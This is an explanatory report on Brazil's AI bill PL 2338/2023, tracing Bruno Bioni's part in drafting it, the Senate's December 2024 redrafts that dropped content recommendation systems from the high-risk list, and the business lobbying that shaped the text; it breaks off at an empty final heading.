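# Bruno Bioni on the Brazilian Senate's approval of the AI bill PL 2338/2023 in December 2024

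## Bioni, the bill and its passage through the Senate

Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian jurist who founded and co-directs Data Privacy Brasil, a research and education organisation. In 2022 he sat on the expert commission that drafted the basis of PL 2338/2023, a general law on artificial intelligence ("PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). Brazil's Senate approved a considerably changed version on 10 December 2024, and the bill is now before the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies.

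Bioni defends the approved text as a workable Brazilian model, but his organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, has identified losses in it. The two positions are best kept separate, because Bioni's fullest signed assessment is a July 2025 article with two co-authors, while Data Privacy Brasil has issued statements under its own name.

### The Commission of Jurists

The Chamber of Deputies passed PL 21/2020, a bill of general principles by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, and sent it to the Senate. On 17 February 2022, the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a Commission of Jurists to draft a replacement for that bill and two others. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, led the eighteen-member commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, responsible for the report and the draft. The commission heard more than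 fifty speakers over four days, collected 102 written submissions and held an international seminar.

In May 2022 the Commission split the work among five groups. Bioni coordinated the third, on risk categorisation and algorithmic impact assessment, according to the Commission's final report, the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented analysis of how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights and of the measures against harm. At the handover meeting, the chairman read out the coordinators and the groups as two separate lists in different orders, according to the minutes, the Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Matching the two lists in order would wrongly put Bioni in charge of innovation policy.

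Mendes credited the five coordinators with producing several chapters and described the Commission's agreement on the final text as unanimous. It seems fair to call Bioni a principal author of the part on risk and one of eighteen authors of the rest. In a footnote to the Commission's report, he thanked Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes, two researchers at his organisation, for their help. The Commission delivered its draft of 45 articles on 6 December 2022, in a report of more than 900 pages, and Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338 in May 2023.

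### How the bill works

Mendes told her colleagues on 1 December 2022 that the design had three pillars: rights for people affected by AI systems, a grading of those systems by risk, and governance duties for the companies and public bodies that supply or operate AI systems (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022).

The bill gives people the right to know in advance that they are dealing with an AI system, to ask for an explanation of its decision, to contest decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects, and to call for human participation. It also gives them rights to non-discrimination and data protection. According to Mendes, these rights applied whatever the system's level of risk. The Senate later narrowed this. Its December 2024 text has a separate article on the rights of people affected by high-risk systems, so people's rights now depend largely on how a system is classified.

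The Commission wanted to ban the uses at the top of the risk scale outright. Mendes listed subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit the weaknesses of a group such as children or disabled people, and "social scoring", in which the state ranks people with a universal score based on their behaviour. But under the Commission's proposal, the authorities could use live facial recognition in public places if Congress first passed a specific federal law with safeguards. Mendes later explained her concern about this technology to senators by citing a survey by the researcher Pablo Nunes, in which 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial monitoring were black.

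The bill's high-risk category, one level below its bans, included systems for school admissions, hiring, credit, essential services, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and border control. The bill allowed these systems but attached extra duties to them.

If a bank bought software to score loan applicants, the 2022 draft would first require the supplier to make a preliminary assessment, a simple self-check of whether the system's purpose is on the list. Because credit scoring is on the list, the system would then need technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, measures against discriminatory bias, and an impact assessment whose public parts would go into an open database. If the system wrongly harmed an applicant, the supplier and the bank would have to pay for the damage regardless of fault, each according to its part in it. The supplier of an ordinary spam filter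 would have few duties beyond basic transparency, but the law would still presume the company at fault for any damage unless it proved otherwise.

The bill assigns enforcement to the SIA, a system of existing sector agencies coordinated by the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. The 2022 draft referred only to a "competent authority". Under the December 2024 text, the sector agencies regulate their own sectors, and the ANPD directly regulates only economic activities that have no agency of their own.

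### What Bioni asked for beforehand

In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA, to examine the Commission's draft alongside rival bills. Bioni testified by video on 17 October 2023, when the dispute was between PL 21/2020, which set out general principles, and the more detailed PL 2338. At the same hearing Juliano Maranhão, another member of the Commission, said that supporters of PL 21/2020 thought PL 2338's governance rules would stifle investment, while supporters of PL 2338 thought PL 21/2020 was too vague to give investors any legal certainty.

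Bioni mainly argued to the senators that principles have no effect without procedure (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). He said a ban on discrimination is useless unless people also have working rights to explanation and transparency, or companies have to carry out impact assessments. He therefore saw a law with a minimum of procedure as a way of taking principles seriously.

He then defended the combination of rights and risk grading. He called some risks non-negotiable, such as cognitive manipulation or addiction among children and adolescents. For other risks, he argued that the grading should depend on the context of use. The same technique, perhaps trained with the same technical parameters, may filter job applications or run a website's chatbot, but only the first use affects a person's access to the labour market.

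Bioni wanted the high-risk list to be flexible. He praised the bill for letting regulators reclassify risks later, provided that companies, civil society and academics took part, since their participation would make the regulator harder to capture. He also wanted one authority with an overview of the whole field to set minimum standards, which sector agencies could raise. He proposed one concrete improvement, a clearer statement of how the future regulator would account for its actions.

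Bioni's requests of October 2023 are the best standard for judging his later verdict, but they are peculiar in that nearly all of them concern the structure of the law. He complained about disinformation, which he thought generative AI was making worse, but he did not ask for any particular use to be on the high-risk list. He also did not mention the recommendation systems that select content for social media users, although the Commission's statement of reasons gives content recommendation as its first example of how AI already affects people every day. A bill could therefore drop recommendation systems from its high-risk list and still meet most of his requests.

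By then Bioni had also made his case for compromise, citing Brazil's data protection law as the precedent. He said that once there was some agreement to start from the draft the executive had sent to Congress, companies, civil society and academics could refine it. The result was imperfect, he said, but it got a rather stuck debate in Congress moving. He wanted PL 2338, which he had helped to write, to do the same for AI.

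### Two reports and four redrafts

The CTIA had 120 days but took almost sixteen months. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes of the right-wing Liberal Party, rewrote the bill as a substitute text, a full redraft that the committee votes on in place of the original, and continued to revise it. Accounts differ on how many drafts he wrote and how many amendments he accepted, so the figures below come from the lists in the Senate's official log of the bill, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

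| Date in 2024 | Text | Amendments accepted in full | Accepted in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June | First report | 1 | 3 |
| 18 June | New report | 16 | 13 |
| 4 July | Redraft | 21 | 20 |
| 28 November | Redraft, as read to the committee | 26 | 29 |
| 3 December | Redraft | 26 | 58 |
| 5 December | Redraft, approved that day | 27 | 58 |

Gomes listed amendment 183 under both headings, so the total is 84 separate amendments, out of 194 that senators had filed and not withdrawn. Amendment 183 is one of those that took recommendation systems off the high-risk list.

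On 4 July the committee's chairman, Carlos Viana, announced a vote on the bill for 9 July, and Pacheco hoped to have it on the Senate floor the week after. Gomes spent much of his opening speech explaining that the bill was neither the "fake news" bill nor the electoral code. He also complained of people who settled a point with him and then reopened it, which he called stalling and "boycott" (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). On 9 July Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to postpone both the debate and the vote, and the committee put the matter off. It held one more hearing, on self-regulation, in September. Gomes did not present a new text until 28 November.

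On 2 December senators filed 47 amendments. Gomes released his next redraft the following day, and the number of partially accepted amendments doubled. Part of the increase came from older amendments that he had already worked into the text without saying so, but 15 of the 58 had been filed only the day before. The committee was due to vote on 3 December but postponed its meeting and approved the bill on 5 December. Between those dates the list of accepted amendments grew by one, number 157, which added an article to prevent the law from being read as a limit on free expression.

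Several of the late changes concerned matters that Bioni's group had covered in 2022. Gomes told the committee on 5 December, in a speech transcribed in another of the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), that he had considerably loosened the rules on both kinds of assessment. He changed the preliminary assessment from an obligation to a "good practice" and removed what he called excessive requirements from the impact assessment. Other changes were closer to what Bioni had asked for. Gomes kept the high-risk list open, so that regulators could add new uses to it, and strengthened their duty to give reasons when they do. The stronger duty addresses Bioni's request for a more accountable regulator fairly directly, though Gomes's stated aim was to limit the regulators' discretion.

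The full Senate voted on 10 December, five days after the committee. By then senators had filed another 45 amendments. Esperidião Amin filed 30 of them and later withdrew 14. Gomes recommended rejecting all the remaining amendments. The Workers' Party, the Liberal Party and the Progressistas, which came from both sides of the chamber, had each demanded a separate vote on one amendment, but all of these demands were dropped before the decision. The Senate then approved the substitute text in a symbolic vote, without a roll call, so there is no tally of individual votes, and no senator had to take an individual position on recommendation systems or any other disputed provision in the final vote. Four senators recorded their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

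### In the Chamber of Deputies

The same decision shelved seven related bills, including the Chamber's own bill, PL 21/2020. As a result, PL 2338 went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 as a Senate bill for review, and any changes the deputies make go back to the Senate. Gomes had said as much in committee, where he called the vote a first step.

The deputies set up a special committee, which held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. In its report on the hearings, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) wrote that a Brazilian approach was emerging, distinct from both American self-regulation and a more centralised European model. This view is close to Bioni's own position on the bill, and other participants might have summarised the hearings differently.

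The bill has made little progress since then. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta said the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, and Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) described companies as being in a regulatory vacuum while they adapted to the electoral court's stricter demands for the campaign. Deputies were still discussing the bill in October 2026. It has not become law, and Congress may adopt a different text from the one Bioni has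 defended.

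## How recommendation systems left the high-risk list

Recommendation systems were on the bill's high-risk list on 28 November 2024 but were no longer on it when the committee voted on 5 December. By then Gomes had also removed one of the grounds regulators could have used to put them back, and added an article that may prevent regulators from using any other ground.

### How a system becomes high-risk

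The bill classifies a system by its purpose, and article 14 lists the high-risk purposes. The list had thirteen entries in Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* of 28 November, the supplement to his report that contained that day's redraft. Even in a listed field, a system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task or plays an intermediate role that does not influence the outcome. A program that files job applications by date would presumably be exempt, while one that scores the applicants would not.

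Regulators can also add uses to the high-risk list. Under article 15, they must weigh how likely and how serious the harm is and rely on at least one of a set of criteria. The November redraft listed eleven, including discriminatory bias, damage that is hard to reverse, opacity that makes a system hard to supervise, risks to physical or mental health, and harm to the development of children and adolescents. Article 16 requires regulators to let the public take part and to analyse the likely effects before they extend the list. They must also give companies a transition period. The sector agencies settle the details for their own markets, and the ANPD publishes the combined list.

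A company can determine its system's risk level through the preliminary assessment, the self-check in article 12. Gomes had already made this optional on 28 November, when he partly accepted an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli that mainly concerned health care. According to his own summary, she had asked on this point only for easier acceptance of analyses by foreign authorities. In the same document he refused to delete the assessment because he considered it important for sorting systems by risk. He told the committee that a voluntary assessment would encourage companies to manage risk actively and not merely to comply, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

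A company that does the assessment may get priority when it seeks certification, and credit for it when the authorities set penalties. Regulators can still demand an assessment, and they can reclassify a system after hearing the company. A company cannot avoid high-risk status by skipping the assessment. A hiring system, for example, is high-risk because article 14 lists hiring. But if most companies need not check, a regulator may discover a misclassified system only after it has harmed someone. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than fifty civil society organisations, calls for the assessment to be made mandatory again in its 2025 briefing for deputies, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*. It argues that this would not hold back innovation, since the bill already exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

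### What the label brings

Article 6 gives people affected by a high-risk system three extra rights. They have the right to an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction, the right to contest the result and ask for a review, and the right to have a human carry out that review. The explanation must be free and in plain language, though companies may withhold trade secrets. The right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Companies must also arrange human oversight of the system. If they can prove that this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, they must find an effective alternative.

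Article 18 divides the technical duties between a system's developer and the company or public body that uses it. The developer keeps records, tests the system's safety and gives the user the information it needs. The user documents how the system works in practice, tests its reliability and checks for discriminatory results. Each must take measures against bias where its part in the system creates the risk.

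Article 25 also requires a company to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before release and to record in it how well its measures against harm work. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) explain in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that the conclusions become public, subject to trade secrecy. This may be the most valuable duty for recommendation systems, because outsiders can otherwise see very little of what a platform knows about its own ranking.

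### The texts of 28 November and 5 December

In the November redraft, recommendation systems were item XIII of article 14. Item VIII, which is sometimes cited instead, covers medical uses. Item XIII applied to internet companies that curate, recommend or distribute content on a large scale and by largely automated means, to maximise engagement and the time people spend. The system also had to be capable of posing relevant risks to free expression, access to information or other fundamental rights.

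The table compares the provisions that matter most here.

| Provision | 28 November 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 13, banned uses | Systems that enable child sexual abuse material, whatever the maker's intention | Systems whose purpose is to enable such material |
| Art. 14, high-risk uses | Thirteen, including content recommendation | Twelve, without content recommendation |
| Art. 15, criteria for adding uses | Include risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism | This criterion deleted |
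| Art. 31, generative AI | Developers must reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, information integrity and free expression before commercial release | Deleted |
| Art. 42, serious incidents | Covers serious violations of information integrity, free expression and the democratic process | Same coverage |
| Art. 77, online content | No such article | Only specific legislation may regulate online circulation of content where this may affect free expression, including AI moderation and recommendation |

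Articles 12 to 16 kept their numbers in the text that went to the Chamber. According to the Senate's log, the full Senate accepted no floor amendments and changed only the wording of article 44, so article 77 probably kept its number too.

Gomes made these cuts in two steps. On 2 December three senators, Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas, filed amendments to take internet platforms' systems off the high-risk list. Marcos Rogério's amendment, number 153, went furthest. It also targeted the criterion in article 15, all of article 31, and article 47, which makes the ANPD the regulator of activities that have no agency of their own. Article 47 matters for video platforms, which do not clearly fall under the agencies for telecoms, health, aviation, electricity or banking.

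In his *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December, Gomes took recommendation systems off the list but defended the criterion in article 15. He noted that the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20 had all taken up information integrity, and he argued that algorithms should not unduly filter the information that reaches the public. He also rejected Marcos Rogério's amendment 157, the source of article 77. Two days later he accepted the amendment and deleted both the criterion and article 31, but left article 47 in place.

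On 5 December, Gomes argued that free expression is a basic premise of any democratic society and that nobody should be able to use the bill against it. He had given the same reason for the smaller cut on 3 December, so it does not explain why he went further two days later. Marcos Rogério told the committee that he had worked hard to remove the integrity provisions, which suggests that Gomes made a concession to secure the vote. The reversal is also odd because Gomes had added free expression to the article 15 criteria only on 28 November, to give that right more prominence.

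### A video platform under each text

Suppose a large video platform has built its own ranking system, which picks each user's next video to keep people watching. Under the November text, the platform would be both developer and user of a high-risk system. Before release, it would have to assess, for instance, whether the system steers unhappy teenagers towards videos about self-harm or ranks creators with regional accents far down. It would have to test for such effects, document the tests, act against bias and publish the conclusions of its assessment.

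A viewer could ask why the system had recommended a particular video. A creator whose audience collapsed after a ranking change could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. The platform would surely argue that people cannot oversee billions of recommendations, and the bill would probably let it use other safeguards instead. Handling the creator's complaint individually would be much easier than overseeing every recommendation.

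Under the December text, none of these duties or rights applies any longer. Zanatta and Rielli point out that the chapter on rights did not change in the last week. But the stronger rights in that chapter apply only to high-risk systems. The platform would still have to tell people, with a standard icon, that they are dealing with AI. It would also have to respect data protection law, avoid unlawful discrimination and correct discriminatory bias. If it aimed the system at children or another vulnerable group, it would have to explain the system in language suited to them and design it in their best interests. Article 17 would still require it to keep the system secure and respect the rights of those affected.

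The bans in article 13 would also still apply, including one on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to induce behaviour harmful to their health, safety or other rights. However, that ban depends on the system's purpose. The platform would answer that the purpose is to keep viewers interested, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

So the creator would keep her right not to suffer discrimination but would lose the bill's right to an explanation that might reveal it. Bioni had warned senators about this kind of gap in October 2023. He was speaking about the bill as a whole, but his point applies especially to recommendation systems, since users have almost no other way to see how these systems work.

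### Whether the listing threatened free expression

Marcos Rogério made the fullest argument based on free expression. In the committee's debate on 5 December, he attacked the concept of information integrity, which the bill links to reliable, precise and consistent information. He asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable or precise, and warned of a "ministry of truth", according to the Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He also told colleagues that this wording had been removed from the bill, which was only partly true. Gomes announced its removal from articles 15 and 31, but Zanatta and Rielli found that the definition of information integrity remained. They also counted twenty founding principles, the same number as in November, when information integrity was one of them.

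Marcos Rogério (2024) made a more careful legal argument in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, relying on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is part of Brazilian law. That article requires restrictions on expression to have a clear basis in law and a legitimate aim, and to be necessary and proportionate. He concluded that only a specific law could impose such restrictions, not rules made by regulators. This is a reasonable objection to letting regulators add recommendation systems to the list later, but it has less force against item XIII, which Congress would have written into the law.

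Gomes objected to the item because he found it too generic and feared that its imprecision would harm important sectors. The conditions on scale, automation and purpose were fairly specific, but the last condition was vague because a regulator would have had to decide when a system posed a relevant risk to free expression or other rights.

Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator who spoke before Marcos Rogério at the same meeting, called the disagreement over information integrity artificial. He said the senators were regulating the companies that make AI, not fake news or the people who spread it. If an AI system wrote an article at a customer's request and it contained false information, he argued, the fault lay with the producer. This example defends article 31, on generative AI, but does not really deal with recommendation systems.

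Coalizão Direitos na Rede later gave the reply that fits them, insisting that regulating these automated systems is not the same as regulating platforms. It cited research on how poorly such tools handle some languages, on discrimination, and on the tools' influence over people's behaviour. The duties in articles 18 and 25 support this view. They concern the system's design and effects, and none requires a platform to remove a post or decide whether it is true. The rights in article 6 would even have helped some speakers, such as the creator whose videos the ranking had buried.

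Regulating a platform's design can still affect content, because a regulator who can question the platform's measures against harm can influence what its ranking favours, and so what people see. The criterion in article 15 was more open to this objection than the item in article 14, because a regulator who lists a system as a threat to information integrity needs some view of what reliable information is. The committee's chairman, Carlos Viana, did not calm such fears when he declared just before the vote that only people who manipulate false news fail to defend information integrity. The free-expression argument was therefore a better reason for cutting the criterion than for cutting the item, but on 3 December Gomes had cut the item and kept the criterion.

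### Whether regulators could put them back

The wording of article 15 alone would probably let regulators return recommendation systems to the high-risk list. Information integrity is the only criterion that Gomes named as deleted in December, so the others seem to stand. A regulator could point to a ranking system's harm to children's development, its risks to mental health, or its effects on a vulnerable group. Gomes defended an open list on 5 December, partly because companies in unlisted sectors would otherwise gain an unfair advantage from risky uses that nobody had foreseen.

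Article 77 makes it hard for the ANPD or a sector agency to add recommendation systems to the high-risk list. It mentions AI recommendation by name and requires "specific legislation", whereas a decision by either body to extend the list is a regulation. The justification for Amendment 157 leaves little doubt that Rogério meant to rule out such a decision. The article could be read more narrowly, as covering recommendation only where a rule may affect free expression. A regulator could then argue that testing a system for harm to children restricts nobody's speech. A court might accept that argument, and it would not have to follow Rogério's intentions, but the plainer reading favours the platform.

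It could also point out that the rapporteur, Gomes, had rejected a proposal from Rogério Carvalho, another Workers' Party senator, to list as high-risk the systems that distribute or amplify content on services likely to attract children and adolescents. Gomes said article 13 already protected minors, but this was a weak answer. He meant the article's ban on systems for producing or spreading child sexual abuse material, which doesn't cover a feed that keeps a twelve-year-old awake, and he had just narrowed that ban to systems with such a purpose.

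Article 77 probably bars regulators from listing recommendation systems as a class. Zanatta and Rielli, Bioni's colleagues at Data Privacy Brasil, discussed the new article under the heading of possible setbacks.

Congress can still return recommendation systems to the high-risk list, although the regulators may not. Coalizão Direitos na Rede has asked the deputies to restore the item in almost the same words, along with credit scoring, which was listed in the 2022 draft but no longer had its own entry by November 2024. If the deputies agree, they should also amend article 77, because platforms could otherwise argue that a general law on AI is not the specific legislation the article requires. A separate law would avoid that problem. In August 2025 the Senate approved one, PL 2628/2022, on the rights of children on digital platforms.

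## What industry and technology companies sought and obtained

Platforms gained most from the removal of recommendation systems from the high-risk list, but business asked the Senate for much more. Gomes granted much of what the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Brazil's main industrial lobby, wanted on workers, and he widened the exemptions for research and testing. He refused to close the list of high-risk uses or to drop the copyright chapter. Business associations made many of these demands in public, but there is much less evidence of what individual technology companies did.

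### How the pressure reached senators

The CNI lobbied openly. It took its proposals to the industry ministry and the Senate, according to the ministry's statement in the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), a report by the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo. A CNI lawyer also spoke at the committee's September 2024 hearing on self-regulation, on a panel that included no trade unionist. According to the Senado Federal's log, the other four speakers included staff of two Washington organisations, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership.

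Technology companies were quieter about the AI bill than about the "fake news" bill, which would have given platforms new responsibilities. Google had campaigned against the earlier bill on its Brazilian homepage, and Meta had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement. Martins (2025), in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, argues that these campaigns hurt their reputations, so this time they left the arguing to sympathetic senators and to experts with ties to organisations the companies fund. Núcleo also found that they worked through associations, law firms and lobbying groups.

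On 28 November, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, Gomes thanked a long list of contributors. They included Brasscom, an association of technology companies, and Conselho Digital, which large technology companies fund. He also thanked consumer and children's rights groups, so being on the list is evidence of access but not of influence.

In March 2024 a delegation of legislators went to Washington to discuss AI. According to Movimento Brasil Competitivo's plan for the trip, *Missão Parlamentar para Washington, DC* (2024), the organisers wanted legislators, experts and officials to learn about the American approach and seek "international alignment". The draft agenda listed US agencies, think tanks and the two Washington organisations that later sent speakers to the September hearing, but no individual technology company.

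Martins nevertheless reports that the delegation met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos understood that staff of these companies had travelled with the delegation, and asked the parliamentary group Frente Parlamentar pelo Brasil Competitivo (2024) what the staff had done on the trip. The group replied that it had initiated the trip itself, and mentioned the companies' representatives alongside those of other industries.

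According to Martins, the committee's vice-chairman was among the travellers. She doesn't name him, but Marcos Pontes held that office. The Senado Federal (2024) granted Senator Laércio Oliveira leave for a mission to Washington on the same subject. Martins adds that two senators, whom she doesn't name, came home and filed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some in identical language.

Senators filed other near-identical amendments. Pontes, Oliveira and Marcos Rogério filed four between them against requiring companies to appoint an AI governance officer, and Gomes accepted all four. On 2 December Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Efraim Filho each proposed that a company should not take on new legal responsibilities merely by changing a system's purpose. Gomes rejected these proposals because a new purpose can change the risk.

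Several offices are unlikely to have arrived at the same proposals independently, so they probably shared a source, though not necessarily a technology company. In May, twenty-four associations from more than ten sectors had sent the committee joint suggestions in the Fórum Empresarial's *Contribuição acerca do Texto Preliminar da CTIA* (2024), and any senator could have borrowed from a document like that. Núcleo's unnamed Senate sources called it "common knowledge" that technology companies draft amendments, but did not link any amendment to a specific company.

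The closest match between industry requests and a senator's amendments involves the software association ABES. On 2 December ABES (2024) asked senators to take content recommendation off the high-risk list and to delete article 15, which lets regulators add uses to it. Failing that, it wanted the bill to state that only a specific law could add content recommendation. It also asked for references to information integrity and free expression to be removed from articles 31 and 42. Senator Marcos Rogério filed amendments on all these points the same day. But he targeted only one criterion in article 15, not the whole article, and he tried to delete article 31, which ABES had asked to reword. So he did not simply copy the association's published requests, although the two may well have been in contact.

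The public doesn't have even a count of lobbyists' visits to the Senate during the three decisive days, 3 to 5 December. Núcleo asked who had attended the sessions, apart from the senators, but the Senate's security department refused to say, classing visitors' names as personal information under the data protection law. The Chamber of Deputies does answer such requests. Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* (2026) used the Chamber's records to count at least 83 visits by technology lobbyists between May and October 2025. Those records don't show what anyone discussed, and the three deputies who replied to Aos Fatos denied that the lobbyists had influenced them. Brazil also doesn't require lobbyists to disclose their clients or meetings.

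The companies have the staff for a campaign. In a count published in 2025 as part of an investigation led by Agência Pública, Núcleo searched LinkedIn and found 75 people at fifteen large technology companies who said they worked in government relations or public policy. According to Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025), Meta had at least nineteen of them and Google thirteen, counting YouTube. Two in three had previously worked in government. The count misses people without a LinkedIn profile and everyone employed by an association. It also doesn't show how many worked on PL 2338, and about half of the 75 took their jobs between 2021 and 2023, when the main fight was over the fake news bill.

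Opposition senators also had their own reasons, and those who already suspected censorship would not have needed companies to persuade them. The law firm Covington reported that several congressional leaders feared the government would use the AI bill to regulate social media, after failing to do so with the fake news bill. Brasil de Fato attributed the committee's vote on 5 December to a deal between government and opposition.

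### The case that business made

Companies based their case on legal certainty, cost and investment. The industry ministry shared their concern about legal certainty and argued that investors needed more predictable rules. ABES added that compliance would burden small firms most, and that start-ups and data centres would go elsewhere. It cited figures that 60% of European companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, and that 55% of small and medium-sized ones call it their greatest challenge. Those figures concern regulation in general, so they are weak evidence about the EU's AI Act, which had entered into force only in August 2024.

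In a more useful comparison, the think tank ITS Rio counted 56 obligations in the November text and found that more than half applied equally to developers, distributors and the organisations that use AI systems, according to Martins. Under the EU's act, most obligations fall on developers alone. This is a serious point in business's favour, because a clinic that buys a diagnostic tool knows far less about how it works than the company that built it. A long list of shared duties could make the clinic pay for checks it can't do well.

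However, a count of duties does not measure how demanding each one is. Some duties also belong with the user, since only the clinic can see how the tool performs on its own patients. The comparison also predates the December cuts.

ABES also complained that the bill regulated the technology rather than its use, and wanted "high-risk systems" changed to "high-risk uses". This seems a weak objection to article 14, which already classifies systems by purpose. It is a stronger objection to the rules on generative AI, some of which apply whatever the system's purpose.

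### The list of high-risk uses

The CNI and technology companies wanted a closed list, so that regulators could act only on risks Congress had named. A company would then know from the law whether the heavier duties applied to it. The government officially held that regulators must be able to add uses to the list as the technology develops, but it may have wavered on this. Jonas Valente and a co-author wrote in a late November opinion article for Brasil de Fato that ministries responsible for the economy and industry had joined the talks and that the government was now helping to weaken the text.

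Gomes kept the list open but made one concession on the criteria for extending it, accepting Izalci Lucas's amendment to remove large-scale use. He reasoned that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion could have imposed a heavy burden. This is slightly odd, since a system can train on a huge dataset and still serve only a few people.

### Workers

The CNI's clearest success came on 28 November. Zanatta and Rielli write that Gomes responded to its requests by removing both measures against mass layoffs and workers' right to take part in algorithmic impact assessments. Valente and his co-author also report that the CNI had pressed to remove worker protections, and add that the redraft dropped a rule guaranteeing human review of automated decisions about workers. All four writers opposed the cuts, and a document from the CNI itself would strengthen their account of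 its role. But their account fits the confederation's open campaign, and no one disputes that the text changed.

Under the remaining article, regulators and the labour ministry are to develop guidelines to limit job losses, improve health and safety at work, encourage collective bargaining and promote training. Gomes defended this on 5 December as a minimum that left the executive to develop policy, according to the Senado Federal's transcript. He rejected a proposal from Marcos Rogério, who considered the worker provisions excessive bureaucracy and wanted to delete them altogether. He also rejected amendments from the Workers' Party senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho.

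Costa gave the example of app workers who lose their accounts without learning why. Under the bill, they can still ask for an explanation and a human review, because it lists systems that manage or dismiss workers as high-risk. The larger loss is to workers as a group, because the deleted provisions addressed cases where these individual rights are of little use. If a company plans to replace a call centre's staff with a chatbot, for example, no algorithm has made a decision about any one employee.

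### Copyright

Business fought hardest in public over copyright, and lost. Under the text the committee approved, developers must publish a summary of the protected works they use. Rights holders can forbid the use of their works, and companies that train commercial systems on them must pay. The payment should reflect the company's size. Research bodies, libraries, museums and schools are exempt if they obtained the works lawfully and have no commercial purpose.

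Twenty-two associations asked senators on 3 December to remove the copyright rules from the bill and debate them separately (Brasscom, *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil*, 2024). As a fallback, they proposed allowing training unless a rights holder opts out. They argued that mandatory payment would make commercial training unworkable and leave Brazil with fewer models suited to its language and circumstances. They cited Japan and Singapore, which broadly allow training, and the EU's opt-out. The signatories included the American chamber of commerce in Brazil and associations of garlic growers and rubber producers.

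Marcos Rogério told the committee that he agreed with protecting authors and objected only to doing it in the AI bill. He thought copyright rules belonged in the copyright law, and that a second set in an AI law would create conflicts between the two. This is a reasonable legal point, though moving the copyright chapter to another bill would have delayed it, perhaps for years.

Gomes adjusted the wording to accommodate several amendments but kept the chapter, on which business faced an equally visible opposing campaign. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, read out the names of artists who supported the text, including Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. Gomes also thanked the broadcasters, a powerful industry with its own works to protect.

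### Research and testing

Gomes largely granted the demand for wider exemptions. On 28 November he partly accepted amendments by Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, and excluded research, testing and development from the bill until a system reaches the market. He said he wanted to encourage innovation. The bill still covers tests in real conditions, so a company can try out a hiring system on old applications without meeting the bill's duties, but not on people who are applying for a job.

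The redraft also allows simpler rules for more kinds of project, including those that serve the public interest or industrial policy priorities. Valente and his co-author saw this as a loophole, and the categories are broad enough for many companies to claim they qualify. The effect will depend largely on how the executive defines them. When Mecias de Jesus asked for even wider exemptions in December, Gomes refused, saying the existing one was already ample.

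### Generative AI

The recorded request to delete article 31, which sets out the duty on developers of generative AI, came from Marcos Rogério in amendment 153. ABES had publicly asked only to remove the words on information integrity, free expression and access to information.

Gomes attributed the deletion to his concern for free expression. ABES's proposed edit would have met that concern and still required developers to address risks to other fundamental rights and to the environment. Gomes thus gave the industry more than its software association had publicly requested. Companies may have asked for more in private, but a bargain with Marcos Rogério would explain the result just as well.

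Developers of generative AI must still make the preliminary assessment, which is now optional for most other systems, according to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*. Gomes also kept further duties for generative and general-purpose systems that pose a systemic risk, meaning significant harm to individual and social rights. ABES wanted to limit these duties to high-risk applications and define systemic risk more narrowly. It suggested a threshold based on the computing power used in training, as in a US executive order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Gomes rejected four amendments to limit the duties. A start-up with a small homework chatbot would therefore have to classify the chatbot's risk, but article 31 would no longer oblige it to look for foreseeable harms and reduce them before launch.

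### Which business groups backed the result

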